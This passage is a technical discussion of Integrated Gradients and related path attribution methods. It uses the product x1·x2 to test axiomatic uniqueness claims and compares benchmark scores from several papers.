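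With the broad-to-fine spectral path, the attributions for a product depend on where the pixels are. Suppose a model multiplies the only two bright pixels in a two-by-two image, which have values of 2 and 3, and the baseline is black. If the pixels are side by side, the image has a single component, so the path is straight and each pixel gets 3. If they are diagonally opposite, each is its own component and the brighter one starts increasing first. With the settings recommended in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, the pixel with value 2 then gets 5.25 and the other gets 0.75.

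### Does the geodesic metric choose a path?

A geodesic is a shortest path under some measure of length. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, measure length using the classifier's gradient and call their method Geodesic IG. For a model with a single output, the length of a path is the total amount that the output rises and falls along it.

This measure can't rank monotone paths from (1, 2) to (3, 4). The product rises steadily from 2 to 12 on every path, so they all have length 10. Credits of 8 and 2, 6 and 4, or 4 and 6 are therefore equally good by this measure. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that shortest paths aren't unique where the model is flat, but x1·x2 isn't flat anywhere in this region. They mention adding a small amount of ordinary distance to the measure as a remedy, but their theorem doesn't cover it.

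When the features move in opposite directions, the measure does rank the paths. In the earlier shop example, the price rises from 1 to 3 while sales fall from 3 to 1, so revenue starts and ends at 3.

| Route | Length | Price | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant revenue throughout | 0 | 3.30 | −3.30 |
| Straight line (IG) | 2 | 4 | −4 |
| Sales first, then price | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Price first, then sales | 12 | 6 | −6 |

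These results contradict the paper's main theorem, which is that a path satisfies an axiom called no-cancellation completeness if and only if it is the geodesic, or shortest path. The axiom requires the absolute values of the attributions to add up to the absolute value of the change in output. In the shop example the output doesn't change, so both credits should be zero, but the shortest path gives 3.30 and −3.30. At least one other path in the table gives smaller credits.

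The proof assumes that a shortest path always moves in the direction of the gradient. On x1·x2, following the gradient from (1, 2) passes through (3, 3.46) and misses (3, 4). The axiom is also questionable for a product, since a higher price and lower sales have opposite effects on revenue.

For images, Salek and Enguehard use an approximation that penalises both large gradients and distance from the straight line. On x1·x2, the size of the gradient at any point equals the point's distance from (0, 0). If the gradient penalty has a weight below 1, the best path is the straight line, and the method reduces to IG. If the weight is above 1, every intermediate point is best placed at (0, 0). A path from (1, 2) to (3, 4) through (0, 0) gives each feature a credit of 5.

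### Benchmark results

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the attributions with areas people had marked in the images. They used about 4,000 photographs from ImageNet for each of three networks, 5,000 from Open Images, and 165 retina scans from a test for diabetic eye disease. The score is 1 if every pixel inside the marked area gets more credit than every pixel outside it, and about 0.5 for random attributions. The ImageNet column below is for Inception, one of the three networks.

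| Method | ImageNet | Open Images | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

Guided IG improves on IG for photographs, but on retina scans it scores below an edge detector unless it uses anchors. The edge detector doesn't use the network, yet it beats IG on Open Images. A method can therefore score well by highlighting outlines, regardless of what the network computes.

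Later comparisons are less favourable to Guided IG. Salek and Enguehard masked the most-credited pixels in 100 photographs from the Pascal VOC collection and measured the fall in the predicted probability. Geodesic IG scored 0.27, IG 0.21 and Guided IG 0.20, where higher is better. Geodesic IG took about 14 minutes per image, compared with one second for IG. On a two-feature task with points in two interlocking crescents, another version of Geodesic IG scored 0.531, IG 0.487 and Guided IG 0.361. Random attributions score about 0.30 on this task, and the maximum is 0.60.

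Many of the newer tests use insertion and deletion curves, which track the network's confidence as pixels are added or removed in order of their credit. Yang and colleagues introduced DiffID, a score that subtracts one result from the other to reduce the distortion from unnatural, half-erased images. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-34 network, local path integration scored 0.547 for insertion and IG scored 0.489. For deletion, where lower is better, local path integration scored 0.257 and IG scored 0.425, but the plain gradient did better than both with 0.175.

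*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* has the widest recent comparison. These are its DiffID scores for a ResNet18 network on photographs of pets, flowers and general objects.

| Method | Oxford Pets | Oxford Flowers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.379 | 0.177 | 0.159 |
| Guided IG | 0.363 | 0.189 | 0.251 |
| IG² | 0.382 | 0.019 | 0.182 |
| Blur IG | 0.546 | 0.263 | 0.312 |
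| Manifold IG | 0.359 | 0.174 | 0.160 |
| Spectral path | 0.521 | 0.253 | 0.342 |

Blur IG and the spectral path perform best on all three datasets. Manifold IG, which keeps the intermediate images realistic, scores about the same as IG. Blur IG and IG² use different baselines from the other methods, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the path. In the earlier comparison from the same paper, giving IG a blurred baseline removed most of its disadvantage.

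The results for IG² vary widely. In Zhuo and Ge's own tests, it scored 0.805 for matching its attributions to the marked objects in ImageNet photographs, compared with 0.536 for IG and 0.599 for Guided IG. It also scored highest on photographs of faces, but on maps of defects in silicon wafers it scored 0.849, behind Deep SHAP at 0.863. The 2026 comparison used random references for IG², which may explain part of its poor result on flowers.

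### What the benchmarks reward

Insertion and deletion curves depend only on how the credits rank the features. From (1, 2) to (3, 4), IG assigns credits of 6 and 4, while Guided IG assigns 8 and 2. Both rank x1 first, so they get identical scores. With a baseline of (0, 0), the product is zero whenever either factor is set to its baseline value, so every division of the credit gets the same score, regardless of ranking.

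Scoring attributions by their overlap with marked objects favors methods that put credit where people expect it. If a network multiplies a signal from an animal by a signal from the grass behind it, a method that gives the whole joint term to the animal scores higher than one that splits the term between the animal and the grass, even though giving it all to the animal hides the network's use of the background.

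None of the reported evaluations tests how a method divides a known product, though some have numerical targets. Kapishnikov and colleagues moved the input along 10,000 closed loops through random points. They argue that each pixel's credit over a loop should be zero, because averaging every path with its reverse gives zero. Guided IG's squared error was about a quarter of IG's on Inception. However, a method that keeps all its credits small will do well on this test. For x1·x2, on a trip from (1, 2) to (3, 4) and back, IG gives both features exactly zero credit, while Guided IG gives them 3.5 and −3.5.

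Zhuo and Ge also used XAI-BENCH, a synthetic benchmark that includes a comparison with true Shapley values. IG scored 0.714, Guided IG 0.681 and IG² 0.833, all below the 0.901 of Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values directly. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), whose paths follow known causes and effects among the features, reports the best match with the true causal effects on its own synthetic benchmark. Both targets assume a definition of credit. A benchmark built from products would have the same problem, because its designers would first have to decide how to divide the joint term among the features.

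## Do the axioms force the straight line?

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan turned to axioms because they couldn't think of an empirical test that would separate faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or the effects of unnatural altered inputs. Their argument for IG has two steps. The first is that path methods are the only methods that satisfy four conditions: completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy rule, which gives zero credit to a feature that the function doesn't depend on.

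The second step is that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Two features are symmetric if swapping them never changes the output. A method preserves symmetry if it gives symmetric features equal credit whenever they have the same baseline value and the same final value.

The 2017 paper states in a remark that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, also satisfy these axioms. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, restate the result with that qualification. The argument therefore singles out IG only among methods that use one path.

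For x1·x2, we can judge each axiom by how far it narrows the joint share L.

### The basic axioms allow any value of L

Take the move from (1, 1) to (2, 3) and rewrite the product around its baseline:

x1·x2 = 1 + (x1 − 1) + (x2 − 1) + (x1 − 1)·(x2 − 1)

Linearity lets us treat the four terms separately. The constant gives no credit to any feature. The second term depends only on x1, so the dummy rule and completeness together give x1 all of that term's change of 1. In the same way, x2 gets the third term's change of 2, and these two changes are the two strips.

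The last term, the joint term, rises from 0 to 2. It depends on both features, so the dummy rule doesn't apply. Completeness requires only that the two credits add up to 2, so L can be any number, including −3 or 7. Implementation invariance doesn't restrict L either, since there is only one function here. Janzing and colleagues call that axiom pointless for methods defined on functions rather than on algorithms.

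The claim about path methods came from cost sharing, where Eric Friedman proved a similar theorem in 2004. Cost sharing uses a zero baseline and non-negative shares, and the theorem also assumes a smooth cost function that never falls when demand rises. Under these conditions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy rule exactly when it is a monotone path method or a weighted average of such methods.

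*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* shows that the theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks, whose outputs can fall as a feature rises and whose attributions can be negative. Its counterexample is x1·x2 on a path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) through (0, 1) and (1, 1). On this path, x1 gets a credit of 1 and x2 gets −1, although x2 ends where it began. The path satisfies all four axioms, but no average of monotone paths could give x2 a negative credit here.

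Detours also undermine the argument that completeness implies sensitivity, the rule that if only one feature changes and the output changes too, that feature must get some credit. The 2017 paper makes this argument, and Sarpong and Commey repeat it in their 2026 survey. *A Rigorous Study* points out that it works for monotone paths but not in general. Suppose the function is x1·x2 and the path from (0, 1) to (1, 1) first lowers x2 to 0, then raises x1 to 1, then returns x2 to 1. Then x1 gets no credit and x2 gets a credit of 1, even though only x1 differs from its baseline. The credits still sum to the change in output, as completeness requires.

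*A Rigorous Study* leaves open the conjecture that every method satisfying the four axioms is at least an average of paths that may turn back. The conjecture needs a limit on path length, because without one the average credit may not exist. For example, suppose the number of laps around the unit square is random, taking the values −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Successive values alternately add −1 and +1 to x1's average credit, so the sum never settles.

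### Non-decreasing positivity keeps L between 0 and 1

The missing axiom is non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative attribution if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their final ones. On the joint term (x1 − 1)·(x2 − 1), the output rises throughout the box between (1, 1) and (2, 3). Neither feature's credit can be negative, so L is between 0 and 1. Every value in this range is possible, because a method can weight the two one-at-a-time orders in any proportion.

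With this axiom, *A Rigorous Study* recovers Friedman's conclusion for smooth models. The remaining methods are exactly the monotone path methods and their averages. The proof adds a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then subtracts the linear function's credits. For example, x1·x2 falls and then rises along the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). Adding x1 + x2 gives a function that never decreases there, with a total change of 4, all of it joint. The credits for this function are 4L and 4(1 − L). Subtracting the 2 that each feature earned from the added part leaves 4L − 2 and 2 − 4L, which matches the earlier table for this case. The result also covers networks with ReLU units if the paths don't run along the corners of the function.

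Sun and Sundararajan had already included a slightly stronger version of this axiom in 2011, and they only suspected that Friedman's theorem would extend to attribution. The 2017 paper stated the extension as a fact and left the axiom out.

Non-decreasing positivity is hard to object to for a product of rising factors, but it allows the Shapley value, both one-at-a-time orders, and every monotone curve between them. The weights on the paths can also differ for each pair of baseline and input, so a method could use L = 0.2 for one customer and L = 0.9 for another.

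### Symmetry binds only matching features

If both features go from 0 to 1, symmetry preservation gives them equal credit for x1·x2, so L = 1/2. A path can meet this condition without being straight. For example, x1 can move to 1/2, then x2 to 1, then x1 to 1. This path still divides the product equally, but it gives x1 3/4 of the credit for x1²·x2², which is also symmetric. Lerma and Lucas prove that whenever a steadily rising path for matching features leaves the diagonal, it divides credit unequally for some symmetric function. The 2017 theorem is therefore right about single paths when the features match.

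From (0, 0) to (2, 3), however, the features' final values differ, so the symmetry axiom doesn't apply. Lerma and Lucas give a formula for a path that is straight when the features match and curved otherwise. Here the path is x1 = t² + t and x2 = t² + 2t, which credits x1 with 3.17 and x2 with 2.83. Salek and Enguehard write that paths other than IG's satisfy the axioms except possibly symmetry. Lerma and Lucas's curve satisfies symmetry as well.

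Lerma and Lucas intended their curves to be monotone, but some aren't. From (0, 0) to (1, 3), the formula makes x1 fall to about −0.56 before it rises. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* has a counterexample without this defect. Each feature follows bᵢ + dᵢ·t^p, where the exponent p is the square of the feature's change. From (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), it works as follows:

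1. The changes are 1 and 0.5, so the exponents are 1 and 0.25.
2. The path is x1 = t and x2 = 0.5·t^0.25. Halfway through, x1 has completed 50% of its change and x2 has completed 84%.
3. In the rescaled square, the path is v = u^0.25, and the area under it is 1/1.25 = 0.8.
4. The output rises by 0.5, so x1 gets 0.4 and x2 gets 0.1. IG gives each 0.25.

The method divides the credit 80 to 20 because the feature with the larger change moves later. When the changes are equal, the exponents are equal and the path is straight, so the method preserves symmetry.

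Strengthening the symmetry axiom still doesn't force the straight line. A natural stronger version requires a symmetric function's attributions to swap whenever two features swap both their baseline values and their final values. The exponent path already satisfies this version. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* gives another example, which uses the straight line everywhere except for two arbitrary, mirror-image pairs of points. From (1, 0) to (2, 1), x1 changes first, and from (0, 1) to (1, 2), x2 changes first. For the function x1·x2, x1 and x2 get credits of 0 and 2 on the first pair, instead of IG's 0.5 and 1.5, and the credits swap to 2 and 0 on the second pair, as the stronger axiom requires.

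Both papers treat these paths as tests of the theorem rather than as methods to use. Lerma and Lucas see no reason to give up the straight line unless another path is justified.

### Free choice of units forces the equal split of x1·x2

The exponent path is flawed because its attributions depend on the units used for each feature. If x2 is recorded in units half as large, its final value becomes 1 instead of 0.5. Both exponents are then 1, and the division of credit changes from 80–20 to 50–50, even though only the unit has changed. Affine scale invariance rules this out by requiring attributions to stay the same when a feature's unit or zero point changes and the model is adjusted to match.

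Together with symmetry and the basic axioms, affine scale invariance determines how credit is divided for the two-factor product. For the change from (1, 1) to (2, 3), let u = x1 − 1 and v = (x2 − 1)/2. The joint term becomes 2·u·v, which is symmetric, and u and v both go from 0 to 1. The two features must get equal credit for that term, so L = 1/2. This argument doesn't depend on paths, so it also applies to averages and to any other kind of method.

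Sun and Sundararajan proved the general result for every sum of a multilinear function and an additive one. Their conditions are completeness, the dummy rule, additivity, affine scale invariance, their version of positivity, and anonymity, which means that relabelling the features relabels the credits in the same way. Additivity is linearity for sums only, and positivity extends it to multiplication by a constant. In a joint term with k factors, the same rescaling makes the factors interchangeable, so each gets 1/k of the term's credit.

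The axiom covers changes of unit and changes of zero point. Most of Sun and Sundararajan's everyday examples concern units, such as giving advertising costs per thousand or per million views, or basketball shooting accuracy as a percentage or a fraction. Their main example of an arbitrary zero point is temperature. Including changes of zero point is more debatable, because prices, quantities and populations have a real zero.

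This doesn't matter with a baseline of (0, 0), where a change of units is enough to turn (2, 3) into (1, 1), but it does matter with other baselines. The geometric path, on which each factor grows at a constant percentage rate, is unaffected by units and treats matching features equally. From (1, 1) to (2, 3), it gives x1 a credit of 1.93 and x2 3.07, so L is 0.47. The axioms so far therefore don't exclude the geometric path for a user who accepts changes of unit but not of zero point.

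### The same axioms leave a range for x1²·x2

When a factor repeats, as in x1²·x2, rescaling the features gives a multiple of u²·v. Swapping u and v changes this function, so symmetry doesn't require equal credit or any other particular division.

It does narrow the range. We can average the earlier path, on which x1 goes halfway, x2 goes all the way and x1 finishes, with its mirror image, on which x2 goes halfway first. For x1²·x2, which rises from 0 to 12 between (0, 0) and (2, 3), x1 gets 9 on the first path and 6 on the second, an average of 7.5. IG gives x1 8, and the Shapley value gives it 6. All three methods satisfy every axiom so far and divide x1·x2 equally.

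A short calculation gives the full range. If a method weights each path and its mirror image equally, x1's share of x1²·x2 from a baseline of zero is

2/3 − ½ · (average of ∫₀¹ (u − v)² du over the paths)

where u and v are the fractions of their changes that x1 and x2 have completed. The integral measures how far apart the features are along the way. On the straight line it is 0, so the share is 2/3. It is largest, at 1/3, when one feature moves completely before the other, and the share is then 1/2. IG and the Shapley value are the two ends of the permitted range, and a mixture of the two can produce any share in between.

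### Three stronger axioms that select IG

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations* closes this gap in several ways. The exponent rule for monomials assigns the 2/3 directly, and the others start from more general principles.

Among methods that always follow one monotone path, only IG satisfies both affine scale invariance and symmetry preservation. The proof rescales any baseline and input to (0, 0) and (1, 1), where symmetry requires the path to be the diagonal, and then scales back. This repairs the 2017 theorem by adding one axiom. The weakness is that the restriction to a single path excludes the Shapley value before any axiom is applied. The paper justifies the restriction by noting that one path takes the least computation. That is a good reason to use IG on an image with 10,000 pixels, but it doesn't help decide whether x1 should get 8 units of credit or 6.

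**Proportionality** requires each feature's credit to be proportional to its size when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For instance, if a return depends only on the total amount invested, each investor's share is proportional to what they invested. Among all attribution methods, including averages of path methods, only IG satisfies proportionality together with linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and affine scale invariance.

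The cube of a sum shows how proportionality, a rule about sums, can determine how credit for a product is divided. Expanding (x1 + x2)³ gives x1³ + 3·x1²·x2 + 3·x1·x2² + x2³. Proportionality gives x1 credit of x1·(x1 + x2)², which expands to x1³ + 2·x1²·x2 + x1·x2². Affine scale invariance keeps x1's share of each monomial the same for every input, so we can match the terms and see that x1 gets 2 of the 3 copies of x1²·x2. At (2, 3), the cube is 125, of which x1 gets 50 and x2 gets 75. The Shapley value gives them 53 and 72.

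The 50–75 division seems fair for two people who put money into the same fund. Similarly, a logistic model passes a weighted sum of its features through a sigmoid, and these axioms give each feature credit in proportion to its term in the sum. But the quantities in most products aren't interchangeable. There is usually no reason to add a cylinder's radius to its height, for example. The paper says that the axiom seems more sensible for cost sharing than for machine learning. Sun and Sundararajan avoided the axiom, citing an objection by Friedman and Hervé Moulin that it applies to only part of the domain.

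**Symmetric monotonicity** compares a feature's credit per unit of change across models and across features. If raising feature i always increases one model's output by no more than raising feature j increases another's, then i's credit per unit in the first model must be no more than j's in the second. A feature that doesn't change must get zero credit. H. Peyton Young used the principle for cost sharing in 1985. Together with completeness, linearity and the dummy rule, the axiom selects IG for analytic models, without any axiom about units of measurement. For ReLU networks, the result also requires non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that uses small steps instead of derivatives.

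The comparison determines how credit for a product is divided. The derivative of x1·x2 with respect to x1 is x2, which is also the derivative of x2²/2 with respect to x2. The second function has only one feature, so x2 receives all the credit when it rises from 0 to 3, which is 4.5, or 1.5 per unit. The axiom then gives x1 the same 1.5 per unit in the product, for a total of 3 when x1 rises from 0 to 2. For x1²·x2, the matching function is x1³/3, and the same steps give x2 a credit of 4 and leave 8 for x1.

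Every monotone path satisfies the ordinary form of monotonicity, which compares the same feature in two models. Extending the comparison to different features excludes every path except the straight line, but it comes close to assuming the straight line from the start. When x2 moves alone in x2²/2, the derivative rises evenly from 0 to 3. Requiring x1 to receive credit at the same rate in x1·x2 amounts to requiring that x2 rise evenly from 0 to 3 while x1 moves, as it does on the straight line.

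### The argument from changes of coordinates

A different argument comes from research on the inner layers of neural networks. Each layer produces a list of numbers, which researchers often treat as a point in a space whose axes they can rotate freely. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) uses IG to measure how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact, partly because IG is robust to such rotations.

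*Interpretability*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, turns this into an axiom. If we rotate the axes so that one of them points from the baseline to the actual values, only the coordinate along that axis changes between the two, so it should get all the credit. The post argues that IG is the only method that meets this condition along with the four basic axioms.

We can test it on x1·x2 from (0, 0) to (2, 3). Let p be the distance in the direction of (2, 3) and q the distance at right angles to it. The product becomes (6p² − 5pq − 6q²)/13, and q is zero at both endpoints. On the straight line, q stays at zero, so p gets all 6 units of credit. If x1 changes first and then x2, the path leaves the line and returns to it at the end, so q gets −1.15 and p gets 7.15.

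In general, the path must be straight if we require it to be the same curve in every set of axes and monotone in all of them. In the rotated axes, q starts and ends at the same value, so a monotone path must keep q constant, which makes the path straight. This argument depends on the curve staying the same. A one-at-a-time method that starts afresh in the new axes also passes the post's test, because it never changes q and gives all the credit to p, but it doesn't follow the same curve as before.

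This demand is reasonable for a hidden layer when its axes are arbitrary, but units such as ReLUs, which act on each number separately, make some axes special. The demand makes little sense for a price and a quantity sold, because nobody wants an attribution for the coordinate q, which would be a multiple of twice the quantity minus three times the price.

Features with a natural logarithmic scale raise another difficulty. Suppose the speed of a chemical reaction is the product of two concentrations. One rises from 1 to 100 and the other from 1 to 10, so the speed rises from 1 to 1,000. A chemist may record either the concentrations or, as with pH, their logarithms.

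| Recorded as | Path that is straight | First concentration | Second concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrations | Equal amounts | 544.5 | 454.5 |
| Logarithms | Equal percentages | 666 | 333 |

Consistency under linear changes of coordinates holds in both rows. It selects the straight line in whichever coordinates the chemist started from, so it doesn't determine which coordinates to start from. With logarithms, a linear change to one feature means a new unit or a new power of the original quantity. The geometric path therefore gives a cylinder's radius the same credit as it would give the area of its base. IG in the original quantities lacks this consistency but, unlike the geometric path, gives the same credit when a feature's zero point moves.

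### Axioms that select the Shapley value

A stronger requirement than affine scale invariance, combined with symmetry, rules out the straight line. Suppose attributions must stay the same under any increasing relabelling of a feature, whether linear, logarithmic or squared. For positive values, we can then call x1² a new feature z, and x1²·x2 becomes z·x2. Symmetry gives z half the credit, so x1 also gets half of x1²·x2, as in the Shapley value. The straight line gives x1 2/3, which affine scale invariance permits because it doesn't require attributions to stay the same when a feature is squared.

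In cost sharing, the Shapley value also has a uniqueness theorem, which Sun and Sundararajan take from Friedman and Moulin. The theorem assumes additivity, the dummy rule, anonymity, invariance to units, continuity near zero and a different kind of monotonicity. Under this monotonicity rule, if the cost never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature's final value must not reduce its share. IG breaks the rule in the earlier gate example, where raising the gate's input from 4 to 40 cut its credit from 0.30 to 0.03. IG obeys the rule for a product of two positive factors with a baseline of zero, because x1's credit, x1·x2/2, rises with x1. Sun and Sundararajan expected the theorem to extend to attribution but did not prove it.

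So each method has a respectable set of axioms. Someone who finds it absurd that the gate's credit falls has as good a reason to reject IG as the investors in the common fund have to reject the Shapley value.

### Where the modelling decision lies

Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it, except the last, which replaces the condition in the row before it. Both features change, and the baseline for x1²·x2 is zero.

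| Conditions | L for x1·x2 | x1's share of x1²·x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and dummy | Any number | Any number |
| Plus non-decreasing positivity | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Plus symmetry and affine scale invariance | 1/2 | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| Plus a single path, proportionality or symmetric monotonicity | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Or plus invariance to every increasing change of scale | 1/2 | 1/2 |

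Anyone who accepts affine scale invariance and equal treatment must divide the joint term in x1·x2 equally, but needn't accept the straight line, because the Shapley value gives the same numbers. For x1²·x2, those axioms don't determine the split, and a user who reports 8 and 4 rather than 6 and 6 is relying on one of the stronger conditions in the fourth row.

Sarpong and Commey similarly write that the uniqueness results strengthen the case for IG without making it free of assumptions, because each result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. That is true of the single-path theorem, but the results based on proportionality and symmetric monotonicity apply to all baseline methods, and their assumptions are in those axioms.

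Even completeness is optional. One reader of Apollo Research's post would give it up, doubting that any sensible method can satisfy it. The reply was that attributions without some such limit hardly count as attributions. Without completeness, the removal effects of 6 and 6 for x1·x2 at (2, 3) would be acceptable, and there would be no need to divide the joint term.
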